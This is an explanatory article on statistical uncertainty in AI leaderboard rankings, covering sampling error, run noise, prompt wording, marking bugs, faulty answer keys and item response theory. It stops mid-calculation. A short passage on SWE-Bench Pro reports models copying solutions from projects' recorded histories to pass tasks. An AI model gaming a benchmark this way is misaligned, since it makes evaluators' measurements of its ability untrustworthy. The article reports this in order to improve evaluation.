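# How AI leaderboard rankings change when noise and the mix of models are controlled, and the case for reporting latent estimates with intervals

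## What does a place on an AI leaderboard claim?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that ranks AI models by their scores on a fixed set of tests. People commonly use one to find the best model for a particular job, according to Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*. Researchers also use the scores to compare training methods and to study how performance grows with model size.

Each test is a benchmark, a collection of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each question or task is called an item. Most items are marked either right or wrong, so a model's score on a benchmark is usually the percentage of items it gets right. A suite is a set of benchmarks that an operator runs together. To rank the models, the operator needs one number for each model. This is the composite score, usually the average of the model's scores on the benchmarks in the suite.

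The order of the resulting table might change with a new set of questions or a different way of combining scores, even though the table looks like a plain record of results. Educational testing has long had statistical methods for estimating how much. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) applied such methods to more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, so that leaderboard is the running example here.

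### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts openly downloadable AI models, ran the leaderboard from 2023 and evaluated over 11,000 models on it. Its article *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* says that one of the company's teams had tried to reproduce and compare published results. The team found this nearly impossible because the scores were published without code or were obtained with prompts chosen to give a model its best chance. So the company began running every model itself, on the same questions in the same order.

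That account accompanied the launch of a second version in June 2024. The old benchmarks had worn out. Models had caught up with the human baseline on several of them (saturation), some models had probably seen the test questions or close relatives of them in training (contamination), and some items were simply faulty. The second version started over with six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Items | Average correct |
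|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Answer multiple-choice knowledge questions from many subjects, mostly with ten options | 11,864 | 34.0% |
| BBH | Solve 23 kinds of hard task, from multistep arithmetic to detecting sarcasm | 5,758 | 49.1% |
| GPQA | Answer science questions that experts wrote to be hard for outsiders | 1,192 | 30.1% |
| MuSR | Work through murder mysteries and allocation puzzles of about 1,000 words | 712 | 42.8% |
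| MATH Level 5 | Solve the hardest problems from high-school mathematics competitions | 686 | 12.4% |
| IFEval | Obey instructions that a program can check, such as including a given keyword | 531 | 41.8% |

The counts and averages come from Hardy and colleagues, who dropped items with missing values. Even the number of items depends on who prepares the data. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses the same leaderboard but keeps 12,032 items from MMLU-Pro and 1,324 from MATH, the latter nearly twice as many as Hardy and colleagues kept.

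The data of Hardy and colleagues cover 4,287 submissions, with about 88 million marked answers, up to March 13, 2025, when the leaderboard stopped taking submissions. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the leaderboard's makers considered it obsolete because models were improving at reasoning and at acting as agents, which the six benchmarks did not assess. The newest models in the data are thus more than a year and a half older than the frontier models of late 2026, and all of them are open models. The benchmarks have aged too. Hugging Face's *What is model evaluation about?*, a guide written for 2025, already lists MATH as saturated and GPQA as starting to suffer from contamination, whereas the average model in this pool solved one MATH problem in eight. The data are still good evidence about how a ranking behaves, but they can't show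 which model is best today.

### From answers to an order

Raw percentages are hard to compare across benchmarks because guessing pays better on some than on others. On a question with two options a random guesser is right half the time, while on an open mathematics problem guessing earns next to nothing. Hugging Face therefore rescaled each score so that the level of random guessing became 0 and a perfect score stayed at 100:

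normalised score = 100 × (raw score − chance level) / (100 − chance level)

GPQA questions have four options, so the chance level is 25%. Normalisation turns the average of 30.1% correct into (30.1 − 25) / 75, or about 7 points out of 100. MATH has no answer options, so its score of 12.4 does not change. GPQA looks much easier than MATH in raw scores but harder after normalisation.

For benchmarks with several subtasks, Hugging Face normalised each subtask score by that subtask's chance level, then averaged the results. The composite is the plain average of the six normalised benchmark scores, and the table sorts models by it.

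This rescaling can change which model is ahead. Hugging Face gives the example of two models on two hard benchmarks, one with open answers and one with two options per question. Model A scores 0 on the open benchmark and 52 on the two-option one, while Model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw average, 26 to 25. Guessing would score about 50 on the two-option benchmark, so the formula turns A's 52 into 4 and B's 40 into roughly 0. B then leads, 5 to 2. This result depends on setting scores below chance to zero. Without that floor, B's 40 would become −20 and A would stay ahead. A rank reversal is a change like this one, where two models swap order because the method of measurement or adjustment changed, even though their answers stayed the same.

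Other choices inside the composite are easier to overlook:

- The formula for MMLU-Pro assumes ten options per question. A forum user, ekurtic, in *Normalization for MMLU-Pro doesn't make sense*, pointed out that many questions have fewer. The maintainers confirmed this for about 17% of them and said they had assumed ten for consistency. A pure guesser therefore scores slightly above zero. The user proposed normalising separately for each number of options, the maintainers liked the idea, and the thread later closed for inactivity.
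- Each benchmark contributes one sixth of the composite whatever its length. MMLU-Pro has some 22 times as many items as IFEval, so one IFEval item moves the composite roughly 20 times as much as one MMLU-Pro item, even after allowing for normalisation. That ratio follows from the sizes of the test sets. Nobody derived it from a view about how much instruction-following matters relative to knowledge.

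### Three questions a rank might answer

When the second version launched, Qwen2-72B-Instruct ranked first with a composite score of 43.02 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked second with 36.67. A reader could interpret that gap of about six points in at least three ways.

On the most modest reading, a higher place means only that a model scored higher on these items under these marking rules. Qwen2 did, which can be checked by arithmetic without estimating anything.

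Most readers, though, want to predict which model would score higher on new items, such as their own questions. Even if the new items closely resemble the old ones, the old ones are only a sample, and a different sample would have given somewhat different scores. The evaluation software reports this uncertainty. In one output that a user posted on the forum (csabakecskemeti, in *How the scores are calculated*), a model gets 52.8% of MuSR's murder mysteries right, plus or minus 3.2 points. The second figure is a standard error, the typical size of a deviation due to chance. Because each mystery has two options, normalising doubles both the distance from guessing and the error, giving 5.6 points, plus or minus 6.3. That model may well have been guessing. However, only the 5.6 goes into the average, and the error doesn't affect the ranking.

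A more ambitious reading is that Qwen2 has more of some general ability, which shows up on these six benchmarks and would show up elsewhere. The composite on its own is weak evidence for this, because very different profiles can add up to the same total. Suppose two models tie on four benchmarks, and one gets 80 on IFEval and 10 on MATH while the other gets 50 and 40. Their composites are identical, but the first is better at following formatting instructions and the second at mathematics. Whether either is "more capable" depends on how we define the term. The second-placed Llama-3-70B-Instruct, for example, scored 4.92 on GPQA, far below the 19.67 of its base version before instruction training, and made up the loss on other benchmarks. To say anything about general ability, we need a statistical model that connects the answers to a latent ability, meaning one that nobody observes directly.

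Hardy and colleagues argue that publishing a ranking commits its makers, at least implicitly, to this ambitious reading. People care about the order because they assume that the composite reflects one or more abilities, and that a difference in the composite corresponds to a difference in those abilities. Either assumption can fail separately. For example, a composite could track ability well from very weak to very strong models, while a half-point gap between neighbours meant nothing.

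Hugging Face's evaluation team advises more caution than the format of a leaderboard suggests. It writes that nobody can currently say a model is the best at any complex capability. We can say only that the model did best on these samples of a specific task, which we hope are a good proxy for the capability, without any guarantee.

### Noise and distortion

A score can differ from the ability it is meant to measure because of random noise or systematic distortion, which need different remedies. Random noise, such as a lucky guess or a sample of items that happens to suit one model, varies from one occasion to the next with no consistent direction. It shrinks as the number of items or repeated runs grows. Systematic distortion shifts a model's score in the same direction every time, so adding more items of the same kind makes the score more precise without correcting the error.

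The leaderboard's mathematics test distorted scores. It required models to end with a fixed sentence announcing the final answer, and a program then extracted the answer and compared it with the correct one. Many models phrased their endings differently. Some put the answer in a box, as mathematicians often do, and the program found nothing to mark. It also failed on intervals, matrices and percentages, and treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different numbers. Repeating the test would have produced the same errors.

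In February 2025 the company replaced the program and rescored all 3,751 models submitted up to then. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the average model was credited with 61 more solved problems, which added 4.66 points to its score on the mathematics benchmark. Ranks changed because the gains were very uneven. Scores of models from the Qwen family more than doubled, and those of DeepSeek models, which usually boxed their answers, almost tripled. The mathematics benchmark is a sixth of the composite, so a model that gained 30 points there rose 5 points overall, which is close to the gap between first and second place at the launch. Many models climbed 200 places or more in the overall table, though the top four kept their places.

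The old marks accurately recorded which models had satisfied the old marking rule, and a user whose software needed answers in exactly that format might even have preferred them. But nearly everyone took them as a measure of mathematical ability, and they measured that badly. A rank reversal alone does not show which order is better. In this case there was an independent reason to trust the new order, because anyone could look at the answers and see that they were correct.

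### Comparing two orders

With thousands of models, there are too many reversals to list, so researchers summarize the agreement between two rankings with a rank correlation. The two common ones, Spearman's ρ and Kendall's τ, are 1 when the orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

They count disagreement differently. For example, suppose two adjustments, X and Y, each produce a new ranking of five models.

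| Model | Original rank | Rank after X | Rank after Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Spearman's coefficient depends on how far each model moved. With no ties, it is ρ = 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of their squared changes in rank. After X, model A has moved two places and B and C one each, so S = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. After Y, four models have moved one place each, so S = 4 and ρ = 0.8. Squaring makes one long move lower ρ more than several short moves that add up to the same distance.

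Kendall's coefficient, τ, is based on pairs of models rather than distance. It is the share of pairs that keep the same order in both rankings minus the share that switch. Five models form ten pairs. X reverses two of them (A with B, and A with C), and Y also reverses two (A with B, and D with E), so τ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for both.

This makes τ easy to convert into a share of reversed pairs. If a share x of the pairs switch and there are no ties, then τ = (1 − x) − x = 1 − 2x, so x = (1 − τ) / 2. Hardy and colleagues compared the leaderboard's ranking with a ranking by estimated general ability and found a ρ of 0.86 and a τ of 0.66. That τ gives x = 0.34 / 2 = 0.17, so about 17% of pairs change order, compared with about 50% for two unrelated rankings. The 4,281 models they kept for the ability estimates form about 9.2 million pairs, so about 1.6 million pairs change order.

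Neither coefficient shows where in the table the reversals occur. If the order of the top ten of 4,281 models were completely reversed, only 45 pairs would switch, and τ would still be above 0.9999.

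## How much can a score change when the model does not?

The same model can get a different score if the operator picks other items or words them differently. The model may also answer differently on a second run, the marking program may miss a correct answer, and the answer key may be wrong. Some of these effects are larger than the gaps between models on a leaderboard, and only some of them shrink as a benchmark gets longer.

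### Which items were drawn

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems. A model solves a problem if its fix makes the project's own tests pass. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed a snapshot of 173 entries, two of which shared the lead at 79.2%. To judge how well such a score predicts performance on new problems, statisticians treat the 500 as a random sample from a much larger pool and estimate how far the sample's accuracy is likely to be from the pool's.

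Let p be the share of the pool that the model would solve. A randomly drawn task scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean score is p. Its variance, the average squared distance from that mean, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). If the tasks are independent, the variances of n of them add up to np(1 − p). Accuracy is the total divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of the result:

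SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

We don't know p, so we use the observed accuracy in its place. For 79.2% on 500 tasks, the standard error is √(0.792 × 0.208 / 500) = 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 75.6% to 82.8%. Halving the standard error would take 2,000 tasks, because n is under a square root. This calculation assumes the entry was chosen in advance. If we instead pick the highest of 173 noisy scores, that score tends to be higher than the entry's true accuracy.

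The interval also relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent scores follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* that this works for benchmarks with thousands of items but understates uncertainty on small, specialised ones. In an extreme case, a model that solves 20 tasks out of 20 gets a standard error of zero.

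On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the same formula gives a standard error of roughly 0.7 points for an average model's composite score, after allowing for normalisation. Sampling of items could easily produce a half-point gap between neighbouring models, but the six-point gap between first and second place at the launch is far too big to have arisen that way.

### Items that come in groups

Independence is often the weakest of these assumptions. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. If a model misreads a passage, it will probably get several questions about it wrong, so those questions provide less information than the same number of questions about unrelated passages.

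Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts a correction from the social sciences. Write sᵢ for the score on question i and s̄ for the average score. Then

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions from the same group. If two questions from one passage tend to be both above average or both below it, their products are mostly positive and the error grows. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel.

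For Anthropic models on DROP, correcting for grouped questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in several languages, but rose by only a tenth on RACE-H, another reading test. The size of the correction depends on how strongly answers within a group are correlated, so an operator has to compute it from the data.

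### Two models on the same items

Suppose model A solves 79.2% of the 500 tasks and model B solves 78.2%. The obvious way to get an error for the gap is to combine their standard errors, √(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.6 points. But that would be right only if each model had received a separate sample of tasks. Both worked on the same 500, and their results might break down like this:

| | B solves | B fails |
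|---|---|---|
| **A solves** | 366 | 30 |
| **A fails** | 25 | 79 |

The models got the same result on 445 of the 500 tasks, so only the other 55 help us tell them apart. Each task gets a difference score of +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. The average difference is 5/500, or 1 point. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, 55/500 − 0.01² = 0.1099. The standard error of the average difference is √(0.1099 / 500) = 0.0148, or about 1.5 points.

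Pairing helps because models tend to fail on the same tasks, which makes the covariance positive in Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B). A sample with unusually many easy tasks raises both scores, so its effect mostly cancels in the difference between them.

Even so, this lead does not show that A is better. If a coin toss decided each of the 55 disagreements, one model or the other would lead by at least five tasks more than half the time. With the same number of disagreements, A would need a lead of about 15 tasks, or 3 points, to reach the conventional threshold of two standard errors.

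Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, using paired comparisons. On most benchmarks, the standard error of the gap between two models was close to the standard error of one model's accuracy. Using the single-model error as an estimate would give 1.8 points here, so the imaginary pair above is a little more alike than usual. Readers who can see only the published percentages can use this estimate, but an exact paired error requires the answers to each item. The exact error also applies to a pair of models, so a leaderboard cannot simply print it next to each name.

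### Running the same model twice

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. When a model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, one early difference can change the rest of the attempt.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three open models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and at two temperatures. They ran every combination ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. One model, DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4% of the tasks on average with one of the scaffolds. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of them at least once but only 15.5% every time.

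The variation persisted even with the temperature set to zero, which should in theory make a model repeat itself. The computers that run models process requests in changing batches and round numbers slightly differently, which can change a word. Lowering the temperature can also change what the test measures. With the other scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's score fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

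This variation does not come on top of the 1.8 points calculated earlier. When a model attempts each task once, the basic formula already includes both the luck of the item draw and the luck of the run. To separate them, let xᵢ be the model's chance of solving item i. With K attempts at each item, the variance of the accuracy is

( Var(x) + mean of x(1 − x) / K ) / n

Var(x) reflects how much the items differ in difficulty for this model, and the other term reflects the randomness of individual attempts. If the model's chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the terms are 1/12 and 1/6. Making two attempts at every item instead of one then cuts the total variance by a third, and making four cuts it by half. More attempts reduce only the second term, so they can't cut the total by more than two thirds, while adding items reduces both terms.

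For DeepSWE-preview's score of 34.4%, the formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points, and the standard deviation across the ten runs was 1.5 points. Variance is the square of each figure, so randomness between runs accounted for about half of the variance in a single-run score.

Run noise usually makes up a larger share of the total noise when two models are compared, because the difficulty of the items affects both models and largely cancels, while random variation between runs does not. Wang had about 1,000 answers to each question of MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, and could estimate item noise and run noise directly. For gaps between models, the standard error from items was typically less than half that from runs. The balance depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, item noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and run noise at 0.8, while the total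 stayed about the same.

So repeated runs can be an easy way to make a comparison more precise, particularly between closely related models. In Wang's example of two training methods that started from the same model, the gap on SWE-bench Verified was 1.7 standard errors when each question counted once, and 3.5 after averaging over five successive versions from training. Small gains still take many runs to detect. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* calculates how many runs are required, and according to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36.

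### How the question was worded

Repeating a prompt does not show whether the model would have done better with different wording. Most benchmarks word each item only one way, and often the same people or the same software wrote every item. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, tested how much the wording matters.

Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Four of the eight tasks were simple word puzzles, such as finding a rhyme or the longer of two words. The other four came from BBH and included spotting sarcasm and judging what caused an event. For each question, they drew 20 rewordings from a set that people had checked, and shuffled any answer options. They sampled 20 answers per question to average out randomness, and did the same with the original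 wording.

A model's accuracy on the original wording differed from its accuracy across the rewordings by up to 15 points in either direction. On the rhyming task, the original wording disadvantaged a Llama model but favoured a Qwen and a Gemma model. Because the shifts differ between models, they can change the ranking. On the causal-judgment task, a smaller Qwen model beat the largest one with the original wording, and the smaller Gemma model beat the larger. When Jo and Wilson averaged over the rewordings, the bigger model scored higher in both pairs.

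They consider the new order more plausible because larger models usually do better. That is reasonable, but it doesn't independently confirm the order, and the task has only 146 questions. They also report that performance on a single question typically differed by 10 to 50 points between phrasings. Part of that difference may be run-to-run randomness, since a model that is right half the time gives mixed results even when the wording has no effect.

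Stronger models seem less sensitive to rewording, though the evidence is limited. In a smaller trial with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, two OpenAI models from 2025, five rewordings per question shifted accuracy by up to about 8 points on movie recommendations and somewhat more on GPQA. Shifts of that size would still exceed the sampling error of many benchmarks.

### How the answer was marked

Rescoring the Open LLM Leaderboard's mathematics test in February 2025 raised the average score by 4.66 points. The models' answers stayed the same, so the increase came from the change in marking alone.

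The basic formula does not account for an error this large. For a model that solves one in eight of the 1,324 problems, it gives a standard error of about 0.9 points, a fifth of the average correction. A narrow interval around the old score would typically have missed the corrected score.

Scores rose most in algebra, by 8.27 points, and prealgebra, by 6.93, and in extreme cases they rose by nearly 90. Hugging Face attributes this to answers in the form of sets and matrices, which are common in those subjects and which the old program handled badly. The old program also misread some answers after finding them. It reduced the equation 2x + 4y + z − 19 = 0 to the number 0, and it did not accept "k = 1" as a match for 1. On the mathematics benchmark itself, the new marking reshuffled the top 20, and Nvidia's AceMath models took the lead.

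The problem extends beyond mathematics. Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka (2025) report in *Lifting the benchmark iceberg with item-response theory* that minor choices in how an operator implements a benchmark can change the ranking of models.

### When the answer key is wrong

Better parsing cannot correct for a faulty task. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent flagged major problems in 25.7% of them, such as missing instructions, tests that reject valid solutions, and wrong answers in the key. The rate ranged from 13.2% in mathematics to 42.2% in safety. Reviewers checked 56 of the major findings by hand and fully confirmed 73%, so the share of all tasks correctly flagged as having a major problem may be nearer a fifth.

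Dropping the flagged tasks raised average performance on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed the ranking. The rise alone proves little, because dropping any set of hard tasks would raise scores. The hand check is better evidence, since reviewers fully confirmed 92% of a sample of 25 findings for SWE-bench Verified.

Correcting faulty items is more informative than dropping them. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected items in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Accuracy rose by 7 to 10 points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the items whose question or answer had been wrong, because models had been losing marks for correct answers.

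A faulty item that every model fails lowers all scores equally, so it does not change the order. The order can change when some models match the faulty answer key, for example because they saw it in training. Land (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found a likely case among reward models, which score other models' answers. One agreed with the wrong labels 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land also traces the spread of such errors to benchmark makers, who often build new tests from old ones and copy the labels without checking them.

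Replacing a benchmark does not necessarily solve the problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, because models had increasingly been exposed to the old tasks. When OpenAI audited that benchmark too, it reported that the pass rate of frontier models on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The audit found that roughly 30% of the benchmark was broken (The Decoder, *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*).

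If both figures are right, the best model passed at least a third of the flawed tasks. Some flaws may have been harmless or made a task too easy. Some passes may also have been undeserved, since the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already found models copying solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

The pattern of models' answers helps narrow down which items to recheck, since nobody can recheck them all by hand. For example, an item that strong models miss and weak models get right is worth rechecking. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) applied statistics of this general kind to nine benchmarks, and up to 84% of the questions they flagged were problematic.

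### What more items would fix

More items reduce only the random part of the error, so the sources call for different remedies:

| Source of error | Effect of adding similar items | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Which items were drawn | Averages out | Comparing models on the same items |
| Randomness between runs | Averages out | Several runs per item |
| Related items | Averages out only if the items form new groups | Clustered standard errors |
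| Wording that varies independently between items | Averages out | Several wordings per item |
| One prompt template for all items | Remains | Several templates |
| Marking program that misses some formats | Remains | A better program |
| Faulty items and wrong keys | Remains if new items have the same fault rate | Auditing and correction |

When a shared error remains, more data can make the usual interval misleading. Suppose a template lowers the score of a model with about 79% accuracy by 2 points on average. With 500 tasks, the 95% interval is wide enough to contain the model's accuracy without the template's effect about 80% of the time. With 5,000 tasks, the interval is much narrower but still centred 2 points too low on average, so it contains that accuracy only about 6% of the time.

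Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, studied evaluations in which one model grades another, where the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions both affect the result. Ordinary 95% intervals ignore these choices. In data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, these intervals contained the right value less and less often as the number of items grew. Intervals that allowed for the choices still contained it 95% of the time.

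An operator can turn some shared errors into ordinary noise by varying their source, such as by drawing a prompt template at random for each item. The score then estimates performance across those templates, and its error again shrinks as items are added. But a marking program that cannot parse matrices will mis-score them under every template, so someone has to find and fix the fault.

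## How is ability estimated from answers instead of averages?

An average gives every question the same weight, so a question that separates strong models from weak ones counts as much as a badly written one that provides no information. Item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for educational and aptitude tests, uses the full table of answers to estimate the characteristics of each question, then uses those estimates to infer each model's ability.

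### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

IRT gives each model an ability score, θ, and uses a formula to convert it into the model's chance of answering each item correctly. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) defines ability narrowly, as a latent measure of performance within a particular benchmark domain and testing procedure, and warns against reading it as general intelligence.

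In a widely used version, the two-parameter logistic model, each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The chance of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Ability and difficulty are on the same scale. When they are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance is 50%. Discrimination determines how quickly the chance changes as ability moves away from that point:

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance if a = 0.5 | Chance if a = 2 |
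|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 98% |

An answer to the item with a = 2 is strong evidence of whether a model's ability is above or below the item's difficulty. The other item provides little evidence, because even a model two units above the difficulty gets it wrong about a quarter of the time.

The simpler Rasch model assumes that all items have the same discrimination. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) tested that assumption on eight safety benchmarks, counting a safe response as a correct answer. Discrimination varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark, and statistical tests rejected the assumption on all eight.

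Low discrimination can also point to a faulty item. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues found that many items with low discrimination had wrong labels (*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, 2025). Random sets of 100 questions from MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, contained 0.75 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.01 in sets of 100 chosen for how much information each question gave about the model.

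A third parameter, c, sets a floor on the probability p of a correct answer, to allow for correct answers that have little to do with ability. The formula becomes p = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). For a question with four options, c might be near 0.25. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, warn against interpreting c as literal guessing, because memorised answers or a preference for one option can also raise it. Adding the floor improved their estimates on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, but results were mixed on four other benchmarks.

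### From a table of answers to an ability

If we know a and b for every item, the formula gives the probability of each of a model's answers at any value of θ, which is p for a correct answer and 1 − p for a wrong one. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole set of answers, called the likelihood. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the θ that makes the likelihood largest.

To find it, we take the logarithm of the likelihood and set its slope to zero. In the two-parameter model, this gives

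Σ aⱼuⱼ = Σ aⱼpⱼ(θ)

where uⱼ is 1 if the model got item j right and 0 otherwise. The left side is the model's score with each item weighted by its discrimination. The right side is the weighted score we would expect from a model with ability θ. The estimate is therefore the ability at which the expected score matches the actual one.

For example, take four items of difficulty 0, two with discrimination 2 and two with discrimination 0.5. Model A solves only the first two and model B only the other two. Both are 50% accurate, but A's weighted score is 4 out of 5 and B's is 1 out of 5. Solving the equation gives abilities of about 0.86 for A and −0.86 for B.

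The weights do not depend on difficulty, so when two AI models take the same items, the two-parameter model gives no extra credit for solving hard ones unless those items also discriminate better. Li and colleagues, who used the three-parameter version, give an example of two models that both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate had done better on the harder items, which were also more discriminating.

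The item parameters are also unknown, so the software estimates them from the same table. Roughly, an item is difficult if few models solve it, and it discriminates well if the models that solve it also do well on the other items. A common method assumes that the abilities in the pool follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It finds the item parameters that make the observed table most probable, then holds them fixed while estimating each model's ability.

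The bell curve also fixes the scale. If we added 5 to every ability and difficulty, all the probabilities would stay the same, so the data alone can't determine where zero is. An ability of 1 means one standard deviation above the average of this pool of models. When we also use the bell curve to estimate each model's ability, it pulls the estimate toward the average. This pull, called shrinkage, is stronger when there is less data.

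Estimating item parameters takes many models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* points out that tens or hundreds of models can give much less precise item parameters than the large samples of people used in educational testing. To get more information from each answer, it proposes using the probability that a model assigned to the correct option, where available, instead of only whether the answer was right or wrong.

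Item parameters can also become outdated. Li and colleagues estimated them for ARC, a set of science questions, from 2,998 models released before May 2024, then ran a short test on 322 later models. The short test's ability estimates differed from estimates using all the items by 0.126 on average, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random instead of by date.

Ranking models by estimated ability usually gives a similar order to ranking them by accuracy. In the data of Li and colleagues, the two measures correlated at 0.99 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and at 0.96 on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a scene. Still, 23% of models on GSM8K and 31% on HellaSwag moved more than ten places between the two rankings, in pools of several thousand models.

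To check whether these moves were noise, the researchers split each benchmark into random halves and ranked the models on each half separately. Rankings by ability agreed better across halves than rankings by accuracy. Spearman's ρ rose from 0.943 to 0.981 on WinoGrande, though only from 0.994 to 0.996 on HellaSwag. A distortion common to both halves could also make the rankings agree, so a comparison across benchmarks is more convincing. Using ability instead of accuracy raised the correlation between GSM8K and the elementary mathematics questions in MMLU from 0.504 to 0.738.

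### Separating general from specific ability

So far each model has had one ability per benchmark. A leaderboard with several benchmarks could instead fit a single ability to all of them, but that can hide important differences. Hofmann and colleagues tried this on successive versions of Amber-6.7B saved during training. The model's accuracy on TruthfulQA fell as training went on, while its estimated ability rose. The estimate gave most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend, which hid the fact that the model was becoming less truthful.

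Hardy and colleagues used a bifactor model, in which each answer depends on a general factor g and on one factor specific to the benchmark. For an item j in benchmark k, the chance of a correct answer is

p = σ(aⱼ₀g + aⱼₖsₖ − bⱼ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here sₖ is the model's ability on the benchmark-specific factor. The multipliers aⱼ₀ and aⱼₖ, called loadings, work like discrimination, with one for each factor. The difficulty bⱼ is subtracted after the multiplication, so it is no longer on the same scale as ability. With six benchmarks, each model gets one general ability and six specific ones.

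The statistical model assumes that all seven factors are uncorrelated across the pool. Whatever the benchmarks have in common therefore goes into g, and each specific factor contains only what the items of one benchmark still share after that. A high value on the mathematics factor means that an AI model does better on the mathematics benchmark than its general ability would predict, though it may still be weak at mathematics in absolute terms.

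A single item cannot separate general ability from specific ability. Suppose a mathematics item has a general loading of 1.5, a specific loading of 1 and a difficulty of 0. Model A has a general ability of 1 and a mathematics-specific ability of 0, while Model B has a general ability of 0 and a mathematics-specific ability of 1.5. The formula gives σ(1.5 × 1 + 1 × 0) for A and σ(1.5 × 0 + 1 × 1.5) for B. Both equal σ(1.5), so each model has an 82% chance of answering correctly.

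Other items can tell them apart. In this table every item has difficulty 0, and both models have a specific ability of 0 on the second benchmark:

| Item | General loading | Specific loading | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematics item above | 1.5 | 1 | 82% | 82% |
| A mathematics item with a different ratio of loadings | 0.5 | 2 | 62% | 95% |
| An item from another benchmark | 1.5 | 1 | 82% | 50% |

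If every mathematics item had loadings in the ratio 1.5 to 1, we could estimate only the sum 1.5g + s from the mathematics benchmark. Adding more items with that ratio would not help us tell A and B apart. We would need the other benchmarks to estimate g, and could then subtract 1.5g from the sum to get s.

### Where the interval comes from

The equation for estimating ability also gives its standard error. For simplicity, return to one ability and the two-parameter model. The weighted score Σ aⱼuⱼ varies by chance. Each answer has variance p(1 − p), and multiplying an answer by a multiplies its variance by a², so if the answers are independent the weighted score has variance

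I = Σ a²p(1 − p)

We also need to know how much an error in the score changes the estimate. When ability rises slightly, the chance of solving an item rises at a rate of a·p(1 − p), so the expected weighted score rises at a rate of Σ a × a·p(1 − p). This is I again. A typical error of √I in the score therefore becomes an error of √I / I in ability:

SE(θ) = 1 / √I

The quantity I is called the test information. An item contributes most to it, a²/4, when its difficulty equals the model's ability, because p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5.

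Suppose a benchmark has 100 items, all with discrimination 1 and the same difficulty. We can compare the standard error of ability with the standard error of accuracy:

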